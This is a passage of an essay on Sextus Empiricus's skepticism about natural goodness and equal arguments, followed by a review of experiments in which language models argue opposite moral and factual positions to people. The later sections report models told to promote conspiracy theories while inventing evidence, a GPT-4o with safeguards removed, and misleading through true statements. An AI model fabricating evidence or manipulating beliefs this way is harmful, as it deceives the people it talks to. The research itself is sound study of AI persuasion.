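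Some of this evidence is poor. Harland calls the connection between such stories and what foreign peoples actually did highly questionable, and an invented Scythian custom doesn't show that real people disagreed. Sextus does at least use the stories to challenge Greek pride. After mentioning foreigners who eat human flesh, he asks why anyone should speak of "barbarians," when the Greek hero Tydeus ate his enemy's brains and the Stoics saw nothing wrong with cannibalism.

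Other examples are not disagreements about the same act. Sextus notes that the law punishes killing while crowds applaud gladiators who kill, but a Roman could consistently condemn murder and approve of the games. The difference between Roman and Rhodian debt law may show only that there is more than one decent way to settle an estate. The disagreement over how to treat aged fathers is harder to explain in these ways.

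The first premise is the weaker one. Sextus sometimes says that a natural good would *be* good for everyone, and sometimes that everyone would regard it as good or be moved by it in the same way. Customs show only what people approve of, so differing customs count against natural goodness only if whatever is naturally good must also seem good to everyone. Snow chills people whatever they think about it, but a healthy diet need not look healthy to everyone. The earth has a shape by nature even though people have disagreed about what it is. Someone who thinks that killing old men is bad by nature can say that the Scythians were mistaken.

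Sextus may not have believed the premise himself. Machuca finds versions of it in Aristotle and Galen, and notes that Sextus says Plato argued from cases like fire to prove that god is good by nature. Machuca also points out that when Sextus discusses causes, he argues that fire does not burn by its own nature, because it burns some things and not others. Since Sextus cites fire as an example of natural power in one book and denies it that power in another, he is probably borrowing premises his opponents would accept.

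### Suspension or denial?

A skeptic who concluded that nothing is good by nature would have answered the question of whether anything is, and would no longer be suspending judgment about it.

In the *Outlines*, Sextus avoids this. Before giving the arguments against natural goodness, he attributes them to unnamed others and says that dogmatists are mistaken about things that "perhaps" do not exist. Afterward he says that the skeptic, having seen so much variety, suspends judgment about whether anything is good or bad by nature. The negative arguments therefore serve to counterbalance the opposing view. Machuca suggests that Sextus didn't need to argue for that view because nearly everybody already believed it.

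In *Against the Ethicists*, however, Sextus writes that a person will live happily by holding the opinion that nothing is by nature good or bad, and that only skeptics teach this. He also says there that people who suspend judgment have the easiest lives.

Machuca reports that Bett solves this problem by arguing that most of *Against the Ethicists* preserves an older kind of Pyrrhonism, which probably goes back to Aenesidemus in the first century BCE. For these earlier skeptics, suspending judgment meant only refusing to say what a thing is by nature. They could deny that wealth is good by nature, because the denial does not say what wealth is by nature. They could also say that wealth is good for a certain person at a certain time. Machuca calls this position moderate ethical realism, the view that things can be objectively good or bad in particular circumstances but not always and everywhere.

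Machuca mainly objects that *Against the Ethicists* is part of a longer work, and that in the four other surviving books of that work Sextus uses "suspension" for neither affirming nor denying. Bett's account would mean that Sextus switched to an incompatible meaning without warning his readers. Sextus does warn them, early in *Against the Ethicists*, that when skeptics say some things are good and others bad, "are" means only "appear." A skeptic who says that wealth is good for someone is therefore reporting an impression, not an objective fact about that person's circumstances. Machuca concedes that the book contains some traces of dogmatic denial, but thinks there are fewer than Bett supposes.

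The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to remove even these inconsistencies by supposing that the skeptic only needs to have good arguments *available* for the conclusion that nothing is good by nature. That works for some passages, but it strains the sentence in which happiness comes from holding that opinion. Machuca's view, that Sextus was mostly consistent but sometimes copied or wrote things he should not have, fits the text most naturally.

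Sextus ends his discussion of natural good and bad in the *Outlines* with another puzzling argument. He says that the belief that things are good or bad by nature disturbs people, and that whatever produces evil is itself evil, so the belief is evil and people should avoid it. If this were his own view, he would be claiming that something is bad after all. The argument makes better sense as a reply to opponents who think that disturbance is an evil.

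Anyone who accepts both premises of Sextus's argument from fire and snow has to deny that anything is good by nature. Suspending judgment is reasonable only for a listener who thinks something equally weighty supports the other side, such as a firm conviction that killing a child is bad whatever the local law says. His long list of customs cannot create that balance by itself, because all of it supports one side.

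### The rebuttal nobody has found yet

Sextus offers a reply for skeptics who meet an argument they cannot answer. Before the founder of your school was born, he tells his opponent, your theory already existed, but nobody could yet see that it was sound. In the same way, the opposite theory may exist now without being apparent to anyone, so nobody should assent yet to the argument that seems strong today.

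Sextus makes the same argument about customs. If Greeks had never heard that Egyptian men marry their sisters, they would have wrongly said that everyone agrees men should not do so. Even where Greeks know of no disagreement about a custom, people unknown to them may disagree.

The history is accurate, since a theory with no good rival today may have one tomorrow. But an undiscovered argument might just as easily support the theory, and nobody can know in advance which kind is more likely or how strong it would be. The two possibilities seem to cancel out, which leaves the listener with the argument in front of him. A follower of Carneades could accept that argument as persuasive and remain ready to change his mind.

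The reply also works too easily. It can answer any argument, so a skeptic who relied on it would not need to learn how to oppose arguments. Sextus treats it as one more way of producing an opposition, but it supplies no actual opposing argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may help explain how skeptics could suspend judgment even when one view attracted them more than its rivals, which must have happened often.

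In ethics, the reply can protect both good and bad positions. A Roman who could not answer Laelius's argument that nature gives the best people the right to rule the weak would have done well to suspect that an answer existed. But the same Roman could have kept his slaves in the face of an unanswerable argument against owning them, by saying that someone would surely refute it one day.

### Weak arguments for mild cases

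In the last chapter of the *Outlines*, Sextus asks why skeptics sometimes use arguments that are not very persuasive. According to EBSCO's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism by Sextus Empiricus*, he answers that skeptics love humankind and want to cure dogmatists of what he calls "self-conceit and rashness." Doctors give strong remedies to very ill patients and gentler ones to the rest. Skeptics likewise save their weighty arguments for people with a severe case of dogmatism and give weaker arguments to people who need nothing stronger.

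Sextus seems to judge arguments as a doctor judges remedies, by their effect on the patient. If two people need arguments of different strengths, no single argument can balance the opposing one for both of them. Suppose one Rhodian is quite sure that the merchant wronged him and another only inclines to think so. A weak defense of the merchant might lead the second man to suspend judgment but leave the first unmoved, even though both considered the same question and the same reasons.

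To choose the dose, the skeptic has to know which of his arguments are weak. If he does, he can tell an argument that works on a listener from one with real merit, and he is deliberately giving some listeners the first kind. He could say that the arguments only appear weak to him, but he would still be treating patients with reasons he finds unconvincing.

### Equal to the hearer, or equal in merit?

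Equal force can be read psychologically or normatively. On the psychological reading, the arguments affect the skeptic equally, and this causes him to suspend judgment. On the normative reading, the reasons on each side are equally good, and he suspends judgment because a reasonable person ought to.

Sextus often describes suspension of judgment psychologically. He explains the phrase "I suspend judgment" by saying that the arguments *appear* equally credible to him, and he makes no assertion about whether they are equal. He also says that tranquillity follows as if by chance, and his comparison with medicine supports the same reading. This reading keeps him consistent, because a person can report feeling no pull either way without holding any theory about reasons, but his report gives nobody else a reason to suspend judgment.

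Elsewhere Sextus seems to say what people *ought* to do. He accuses dogmatists of rashness and says that certain patterns of argument compel people to suspend judgment. Later skeptics had five of these patterns, which Sextus calls modes. One appeals to disagreement among people, and another to the way things appear differently to different observers. The other three concern attempts to prove something, and the merchant's case can illustrate them.

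Antipater says that the merchant must speak up because people have a duty to look after one another. The skeptic asks why anyone should believe in that duty. If Antipater gives a reason, the skeptic asks for a reason for that reason, and so on without end. If Antipater supports the duty by pointing to cases like the merchant's, he is arguing in a circle. If he simply assumes the duty, the skeptic assumes the opposite, and Sextus says that one bare assumption is as credible as the other. Neither Antipater nor Diogenes then has the stronger argument.

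But a speaker who says that the merchant may poison the Rhodians can also assume whatever he likes, and he can use the same three questions to defeat anyone who tries to prove him wrong. Almost nobody would find him as convincing as Antipater. On the psychological reading, the skeptic therefore cannot suspend judgment about poisoning, because the two sides do not seem equally convincing to him. On the normative reading, he has to suspend judgment anyway, unless he rejects the principle that a belief without a complete proof is no better than its opposite. Anaxagoras' proof that snow is black raises the same problem, since it probably left few people unsure of the color of snow.

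Scholars have tried to explain how Sextus could use such arguments without believing the principle behind them. Striker, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks the modes show dogmatists that they ought to suspend judgment by their own standards. Stoics who demand proof, for example, must suspend judgment when they have none left to give. On this reading Sextus need not accept the principle himself, but anyone who never demanded complete proof can ignore the modes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the skeptic to a student in a seminar on free will who feels drawn to one view but recognizes that the arguments have not settled the matter. This familiar and sensible state of mind is a judgment about the quality of the arguments, so it fits the normative reading and does not require the arguments to feel equally convincing.

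Another dispute is whether skeptics find the balance or produce it. In Sextus's story, the first skeptics look for the truth and come upon equal arguments. But he also says that skeptics study nature so that they can oppose every account with an equal one, and for the sake of tranquillity. He reports that some skeptics turned the motto about equal arguments into an instruction to one another, "let us oppose" an equal argument to every dogmatic one. They did this so that no dogmatist could mislead them into abandoning the search and losing their tranquillity.

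According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars disagree about whether this still counts as inquiry. Some think skeptics are not looking for truth at all. Others think they are, because they follow the norms of honest investigation, or because they want both truth and tranquillity. On the encyclopedia's account, Svavarsson (2024) holds that the skeptic's method aims at truth but the motive for using it does not.

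That distinction helps, since a doctor may run an honest test for the fee. But here the motive affects when the inquiry ends. Someone who wants the truth keeps examining two balanced arguments in the hope that one will fail, while someone who wants tranquillity can stop once they balance, and strengthens the weaker one if they don't. Because he decides how hard to argue each side and when to stop, the balance he reaches mainly shows that he is good at balancing arguments. Sextus could reply that dogmatists strengthen the side they started with and stop when it is clearly ahead. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make his own procedure more reliable.

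### Acting without beliefs about good and bad

Sextus answers the objection that a person without beliefs could not act by saying that skeptics follow appearances. He lists four sources of guidance. Nature makes people able to perceive and think. Feelings such as hunger and thirst drive them to eat and drink. Laws and customs lead them to treat piety as good and impiety as bad. Training in a craft lets them practice it.

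Scholars of Sextus have argued most about whether this is a life without *any* beliefs. Frede thought skeptics gave up only beliefs they had reached by weighing reasons, as philosophers and scientists do, and kept those that simply came to them, such as that it is daytime. Burnyeat and Jonathan Barnes thought skeptics gave up all beliefs and only acknowledged how things seemed. On Barnes's account, a skeptic drives on the right because that is the custom, without believing that it is the custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors Frede's view. In ethics the difference is smaller than it looks, because both sides agree that arguments don't lead the skeptic to accept that piety is good.

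The harder difficulty is that Sextus spends pages showing how customs conflict and then tells the skeptic to follow his own. Sextus reports that the Scythians cut old men's throats. A skeptic raised among them would believe neither that this was right nor that it was wrong, so he would follow the custom. The advice gives him no way to choose when customs conflict within one city, as the law against killing conflicts with the applause for gladiators. It would not help the merchant in Rhodes much either, unless traders there had a settled practice about announcing other people's ships.

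In the strongest version of the objection, which Sextus discusses in *Against the Ethicists*, a tyrant orders the skeptic to do something unspeakable. The skeptic either refuses and accepts death or obeys to escape torture. Critics say that in both cases he chooses one thing and avoids another, so he must believe that one of them is better.

Sextus replies that the skeptic does not live by philosophical theory, and in ordinary life can choose and avoid things as other people do. Faced with the tyrant, he will perhaps choose according to the laws and customs he grew up with. He will also bear the ordeal more easily than a dogmatist, because he doesn't add the opinion that what is happening to him is bad by nature.

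This answers the charge of inconsistency well. Bett points out that the critics were asking whether the skeptic could make either decision without a belief about good and bad, and people do many things out of habit and upbringing. A soldier can stay at his post because deserting is unthinkable to him, without relying on any view about what is good by nature.

Most modern readers, however, want to know whether the skeptic would refuse, and Sextus says only "perhaps." A skeptic from a city that honored resistance to tyrants might well refuse, while one from a city where people had obeyed tyrants for generations would probably obey, and his philosophy would give him no reason to regret it. Bett finds this way of life strikingly passive and conformist, but he doesn't think the main cause is the skeptic's lack of belief in natural goodness. Someone can doubt that anything is good by nature and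 still think it matters enormously whether the tyrant's victim lives. A skeptic who thought so would be as troubled by the order as anyone else, and would lose the tranquillity he took up skepticism to find.

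## Experiments in which language models argue opposite moral positions to people

Sextus predicted that someone who finds two opposed arguments equally convincing will stop believing either conclusion. Researchers have since had language models argue for opposite answers to the same moral question, usually the trolley problem, and recorded what people decided. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, though both acts kill one person to save five.

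### Contradictory advice from an early ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in late 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied only the wording and started a new conversation each time. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it, and they kept three of each. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the six answers and a trolley case, and asked for their own judgment. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

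Readers tended to follow whichever answer they had seen. In the footbridge case, the advice changed the majority verdict. Telling readers that the advice came from ChatGPT made almost no difference. Four in five readers said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the verdicts they thought they would have given also depended on which advice they had read. Many people on each side had apparently adopted the view they read and believed they already held it.

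The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers analyzed only the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense to study people who took the advice in. But the effect on all readers was probably smaller, and the rule could distort the comparison if people who disliked the advice were more likely to misremember it. The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice, so it can show that readers of opposite answers reached different verdicts, but not whether both answers influenced people or only one did.

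Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing comparison by asking 111 Japanese adults for their judgments without advice. Of these, 50.5 percent approved of flipping the switch and 22.5 percent of pushing the stranger off the footbridge. Ikeda then showed arguments from GPT-4 to a much larger second sample. Eight university students had rated the persuasiveness of candidate arguments from 1 to 10, and Ikeda chose arguments with similar ratings for the two sides, averaging 8.2. The advice moved judgments about the switch in the direction it recommended but had no detectable effect on judgments about the footbridge.

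The students had rated the footbridge arguments about as highly as the switch arguments, so their ratings did not predict which arguments would change anyone's mind. They may have been rating how well the arguments were written. Readers' existing convictions also matter, and Ikeda suggests that strong negative feelings, such as the horror of pushing someone to his death, make a judgment resistant to advice. But his no-advice group came from a separate survey that included other questions, and with about a hundred people in each group, he could have missed a modest effect in the footbridge case.

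People in these experiments may also have been influenced by the advice itself, not only by the arguments for it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel and his coauthors gave some people ChatGPT's advice with an argument and others the advice alone, and both kinds of advice changed people's judgments. Readers who followed contradictory advice in the first experiment may therefore have deferred to an apparent authority, or been unsure and glad of a suggestion, without finding both arguments good.

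### Chatbots with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu and colleagues let people discuss moral dilemmas in a chat, where they could question the advice instead of only reading it. Each person talked to one of two chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had programmed one with deontological principles and the other with utilitarian ones.

To see how each chatbot changed the two inclinations, the researchers needed to score them separately. The trolley problem alone can't provide separate scores, because anyone who approves of the sacrifice looks both more utilitarian and less deontological. The researchers therefore used process dissociation, a method that combines two sets of ten dilemmas. In the first set, harming someone brings about a greater good, so the harm is acceptable under utilitarianism but not under deontology. In the second, a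 similar harm does too little good to justify it, so it is wrong under both theories.

Someone who cares only about outcomes will accept the harm in the first set and reject it in the second. Someone who cares only about a rule against harming people will reject it in both. The scores follow from this:

- The utilitarian score is the share of harms a person rejects in the second set minus the share they reject in the first.
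- The deontological score is the share of harms they reject in the first set, divided by one minus the utilitarian score.

Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten poorly justified harms and five of the ten beneficial ones. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her deontological score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. If she later rejects only three of the beneficial harms, her utilitarian score rises to 0.6, while her deontological score falls only to 0.75. The deontological score can't be calculated for someone with a utilitarian score of 1, because that would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers had to exclude the few people who answered that way.

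In the first experiment, participants judged the 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The researchers enrolled 160 people and analyzed 124. Most of the others had missed a session. The table gives the average rescaled scores, which can be negative.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
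|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. Both increases had a partial eta squared of 0.43, which means that a shift common to the whole group accounted for roughly 43 percent of the change in people's scores and individual differences accounted for the rest. After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

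The two increases were almost identical, at 0.83 and 0.84 points. None of the other experiments comes as close to showing that a language model can argue for two opposed moral theories with equal success. But the scores measure different inclinations, so a point on one may not be equivalent to a point on the other. The increases also come from two different groups, so the averages could match even if every individual would find one chatbot much more convincing than the other.

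Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalized what they had heard and that the utilitarian change lasted better. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Over the two weeks, the deontological score fell by 0.23 points and the utilitarian score by 0.16. Only the first decline was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to establish that one kind of persuasion fades faster. The first claim is also uncertain because participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier decisions on particular cases without changing their general outlook.

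The second experiment, with 274 American participants, tested whether the change extended to questions that nobody had discussed. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, each chatbot again raised the inclination it argued for, by 0.77 standard deviations for the deontological chatbot and 0.67 for the utilitarian one. But this time the deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian inclination, by 0.75. People who had talked with it were more attached to rules and gave less weight to utilitarian considerations, which they had not heard anyone defend.

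Participants then rated how much they agreed with 11 proposed policies and how willing they were to vote for them. The policies included abortion rights, mandatory vaccination, the death penalty, firearm restrictions and legal assisted dying. The researchers estimated how much each chatbot had changed these ratings by changing people's moral inclinations. By changing their deontological inclination, the deontological chatbot reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with 10. The largest effect on agreement was for abortion rights, about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who judge by outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

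It is odd for one moral theory to count against all 11 policies, since a deontologist might well support assisted dying out of respect for the patient's own decision. The researchers suggest that people who are anxious not to break a moral rule prefer to leave existing laws alone. But the chatbot may mainly have made people readier to say no. The deontological score can't distinguish these explanations, because anyone who rejects every harmful act gets a high score, whatever their reason. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the conversations affected policy ratings only by changing people's moral inclinations. The researchers could assign the chatbots at random but not the inclinations, so something else that the conversations changed might explain the ratings.

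### Arguing against whatever people had said

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues asked 130 people in Japan to judge both trolley cases on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate." Of these people, 56 were aged 19 to 28 and 74 were aged 65 to 83. They also rated their confidence and how difficult the decision had been. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. The researchers had prepared these arguments in advance, so everyone who gave the same verdict on a case saw the same argument. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the case again.

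In the switch case, 42 people (32.31 percent) reversed their verdict, and in the footbridge case 48 (36.92 percent) did. Only 35 people had initially approved of pushing the stranger, so at least 13 of the 48 must have moved from disapproving to approving. This differs from Ikeda's finding that advice did not change footbridge verdicts, perhaps because a direct reply to a person's own answer is harder to ignore than general advice.

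At least 49 participants approved of flipping the switch but disapproved of pushing the stranger, so they read an argument against sacrificing one person for five in the first case and an argument for it in the second. Anyone persuaded by both arguments would end up willing to push the stranger but not to flip the switch, a combination that neither a utilitarian nor a deontologist is likely to defend.

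Tamura and colleagues note that they did not test counterarguments by human writers, so they can't say whether those from a language model have any special effect. A more serious problem is that the experiment had no control group that judged the cases twice without reading an argument, because people also change their moral verdicts on their own.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people's moral judgments change over time. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and to judge them again six to eight days later. On average, 14 percent of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. In the footbridge case, 10 percent did.

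Subtracting 10 from 36.92 gives a rough estimate that the counterarguments caused about 27 percentage points of the footbridge reversals. The estimate can only be rough because the two experiments were so different. Tamura's participants answered twice in one session, which should make their answers more stable than answers given a week apart. On the other hand, the scale in the British study had a midpoint, so a person had to move at least two steps to count as reversing, while one step was enough in Japan. Participants may also think that an experimenter who repeats their answer and then plays an argument against it wants a different one. The arguments probably caused many of the reversals, though fewer than the reported percentages suggest.

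Without a control group, the study also can't show that uncertainty makes people easier to persuade, because unsure people probably change their answers more often anyway. In the switch case, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 43 percent lower odds of reversing a decision. In the footbridge case, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant (p = .06). In both cases, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it.

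Neither trust in AI nor previous experience with language models predicted reversal in either case. Ikeda also found that trust in AI was unrelated to following its advice. Tamura and colleagues infer that people responded to the content of the arguments and not to their general opinion of the source. That is reasonable, but their questionnaire was about AI in general, and a person who distrusts AI might still have been impressed by this particular argument. They describe their tests as exploratory and did not preregister their analysis.

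### When the same person hears both sides

Carneades reportedly gave both of his speeches to the Romans. In the experiments described so far, each person heard a language model argue only one side of a given case, so the results can't show whether hearing both sides would lead people to suspend judgment.

Combining the results from the two groups doesn't show how hearing both arguments would affect a listener. If one argument moves listeners toward a verdict and another moves them equally far away from it, the effects might cancel out. A listener who began fairly sure that pushing the stranger is wrong would then still be fairly sure of it. Sextus, however, predicted that she would end up undecided. She might also side with whoever spoke last, or accept the argument that suits her and find fault with the other.

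These experiments would probably have missed any suspension of judgment. Ikeda's participants had to call the sacrifice right or wrong, and Lyu's had to call each act appropriate or not. Tamura's scale had no midpoint, so participants who could no longer decide had to choose "somewhat appropriate" or "somewhat inappropriate," and that choice might have been counted as a reversal.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared human and language-model decisions about which patient should receive a transplant. When the considerations were closely balanced, human participants often chose an option that expressed indecision. The models chose it far less often, even an older version of Claude, which chose it more than the other models did. Nobody had argued with the human participants, so the facts of the case alone led some of them to something like suspension of judgment.

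Advice from an AI system may make people less willing to suspend judgment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered factual questions and could decline to answer. Those without access to AI advice declined 36% of the time. Those who could ask for advice declined much less often and were nearly twice as confident in their answers. They declined less often even when the researchers made sure that all the advice was wrong. But the researchers showed only one answer to each question, and a pair of conflicting answers might have had the opposite effect.

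The best tests of hearing both sides do not involve language models. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. The reasons did little to change people's decisions. In a related study of political issues, Stanley asked people to consider many reasons on both sides. In many cases, those who kept their original position became more confident that it was the better one.

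This increase in confidence is nearly the opposite of what Sextus would lead us to expect, but it doesn't refute him. He predicted suspension of judgment for people who find the two sides equally convincing, and these people did not. They rated the reasons for their own position more highly, even after the researchers allowed for how much they already knew about the issue and how new the reasons were to them. The study instead raises doubt about how often his condition is met, since a person who already has an opinion may rarely find two opposed arguments equally convincing, even if a neutral judge would. The increase also comes only from people who kept their position, which excludes anyone whom the opposing reasons unsettled enough to switch.

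Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured changes in people's confidence, but neither showed them opposing moral arguments. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants judged everyday dilemmas from an online forum and rated their confidence. Some then learned what percentage of other people agreed and disagreed with them, and everyone judged the dilemmas again. This tested whether learning that a question is controversial changes people's confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded people's confidence before and after they read a debate between two AI speakers, but the debates were about scientific facts, and readers had to choose one of two statements.

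A direct test of Sextus's prediction would combine parts of these designs. Each participant would judge a moral case, read a language model's best argument for each verdict in random order, and judge the case again with the option of declining. A second group would judge the case twice without reading anything, to show how many people change their verdict or decline without seeing the arguments. The researchers would also need to ask participants how convincing they found each argument, to check that the two were equally convincing, as Sextus's condition requires. And they would have to distinguish participants who can't decide, and so have suspended judgment, from those who have concluded that either choice is permissible.

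Krügel and colleagues recommended that chatbots decline to give moral verdicts and ideally offer arguments on both sides, with a caveat, but they did not test this proposal. If people respond to a chatbot's arguments as they did to the reasons in Stanley's study, many users would become more certain of what they already believed.

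## Experiments in which one of the two sides is known to be false

A language model can persuade some people that pushing a stranger off the footbridge is right and others that it is wrong. The two arguments may work equally well because the reasons on each side are equally good, or because listeners respond to something other than good reasons. Nobody can look up the answer to the footbridge question, but researchers can test the model on questions whose answers are known. If it persuades people of false answers as easily as true ones, its equal success on both sides of the footbridge question is no evidence that the reasons are equally good.

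Factual questions can test whether people find arguments for the truth more persuasive, because the right answer is known. If a model's arguments for a true answer persuade people more than its arguments for a false one, truth has the advantage that Aristotle claimed for it. If both persuade people equally, a listener who finds two moral arguments equally persuasive can't infer from this alone that the reasons on each side are equally strong.

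### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they also told the model to sound like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence.

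One of these experiments used the standard version of GPT-4o and 814 participants. Belief rose by an average of 11.9 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by an average of 12.9 points among people who heard the case against it. The one-point difference between the sizes of these changes could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on the two sides was far from equal. The researchers had an AI system with web access check the theories. It rated about nine in ten of them false and 2 percent true. It also rated 22.8 percent of GPT-4o's factual claims for the theories false, and 4.5 percent of its claims against them. The checker could be wrong about individual theories, but it would have to be wrong about most of them for the two sides to have had equally good evidence.

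One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed that it does and invented several pieces of evidence. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99.

Participants also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a conspiracy theory, and said they had learned more new information, but they did not find it more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that a case for a conspiracy seems more informative because it defies expectations. If so, ratings of an argument's quality, which some of the trolley experiments used, may partly measure how surprising the argument was.

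Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth, even though the average effects were about equal. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The other experiments showed the same pattern. Perhaps good evidence sometimes convinces people that a theory is false, while invented evidence mostly makes it seem possible. But the researchers noticed the pattern only when they looked through the results afterward, and the scale's upper limit of 100 may explain part of it. Participants in the GPT-4o experiment started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

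Corrections worked well. After the standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information, then talked with a second model that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case *against* their theory also had a correcting conversation, and it did not undo the effect of the first, so the correction did not simply reverse whatever people had heard before. But participants also knew from the notice that the first speaker was unreliable, which listeners to opposed speeches are seldom told.

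### Arguing without inventing evidence

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case for a theory raised belief by 4.55 points, roughly a third as much as before. The case against it lowered belief by 10.98 points, about as much as before.

Part of the change came from GPT-4o failing to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64 percent as large as when it was free to invent evidence. The researchers did not register this experiment in advance and call its results exploratory, but the difference between the two sides was large.

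The defendant in Antiphon's First Tetralogy relied on the same freedom when he suggested there were passersby whom nobody had reported. If the court had forbidden both speakers to suppose anything without evidence, he would have lost much more of his case than the prosecutor. Similarly, a rule against invention does little harm to someone defending a true conclusion, who can use what actually happened.

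It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since belief in the theories still rose. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a speaker could truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, but leave out that nothing connects those experiments with the trails behind aircraft. A listener who checked each claim would find no mistake.

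The last experiment again allowed the models to make things up. It used four newer models and had 1,272 participants. The table compares three of the newer models with GPT-4o.

| Model | Average rise in belief after the case for the theory | Average fall in belief after the case against it | Share of claims for the theory rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% |
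| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The true side was more persuasive than the false side with Gemini 3 Pro and less persuasive with Claude Opus 4.6, so these models show no consistent truth advantage. Models that invented more evidence were not more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most and made false claims at about half the rate of the other two new models.

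The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21.4 percent of the conversations where it had instructions to do so, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This advantage for the truth comes from how a company trained one model, and a person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can use a different one.

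The researchers also asked these participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favor by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 increased that share by less than 9 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, people can be persuaded of something they would hesitate to defend in front of others. However, nobody actually published the posts.

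### How many claims, and how many true ones

Political questions often have no agreed answer, but speakers on both sides make factual claims that researchers can check. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly by using another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 percent accurate.

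The models were most persuasive when they were instructed to provide facts and evidence, and strategies that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive. The most persuasive methods also tended to produce less accurate claims. For example, 62 percent of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to focus on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

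This could mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths, or that a model told to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. The researchers tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1, to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than a model told simply to provide information, but it was no more persuasive. So the extra falsehoods in the earlier result were probably a side effect of making more claims.

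The questions asked probably explain the apparent conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where forbidding false claims weakened the case for a theory. Both sides of a dispute about nuclear power or housing have plenty of true facts to use, so permission to lie adds little. A defender of a false conspiracy theory has few such facts and soon has to make claims up or mislead with true ones.

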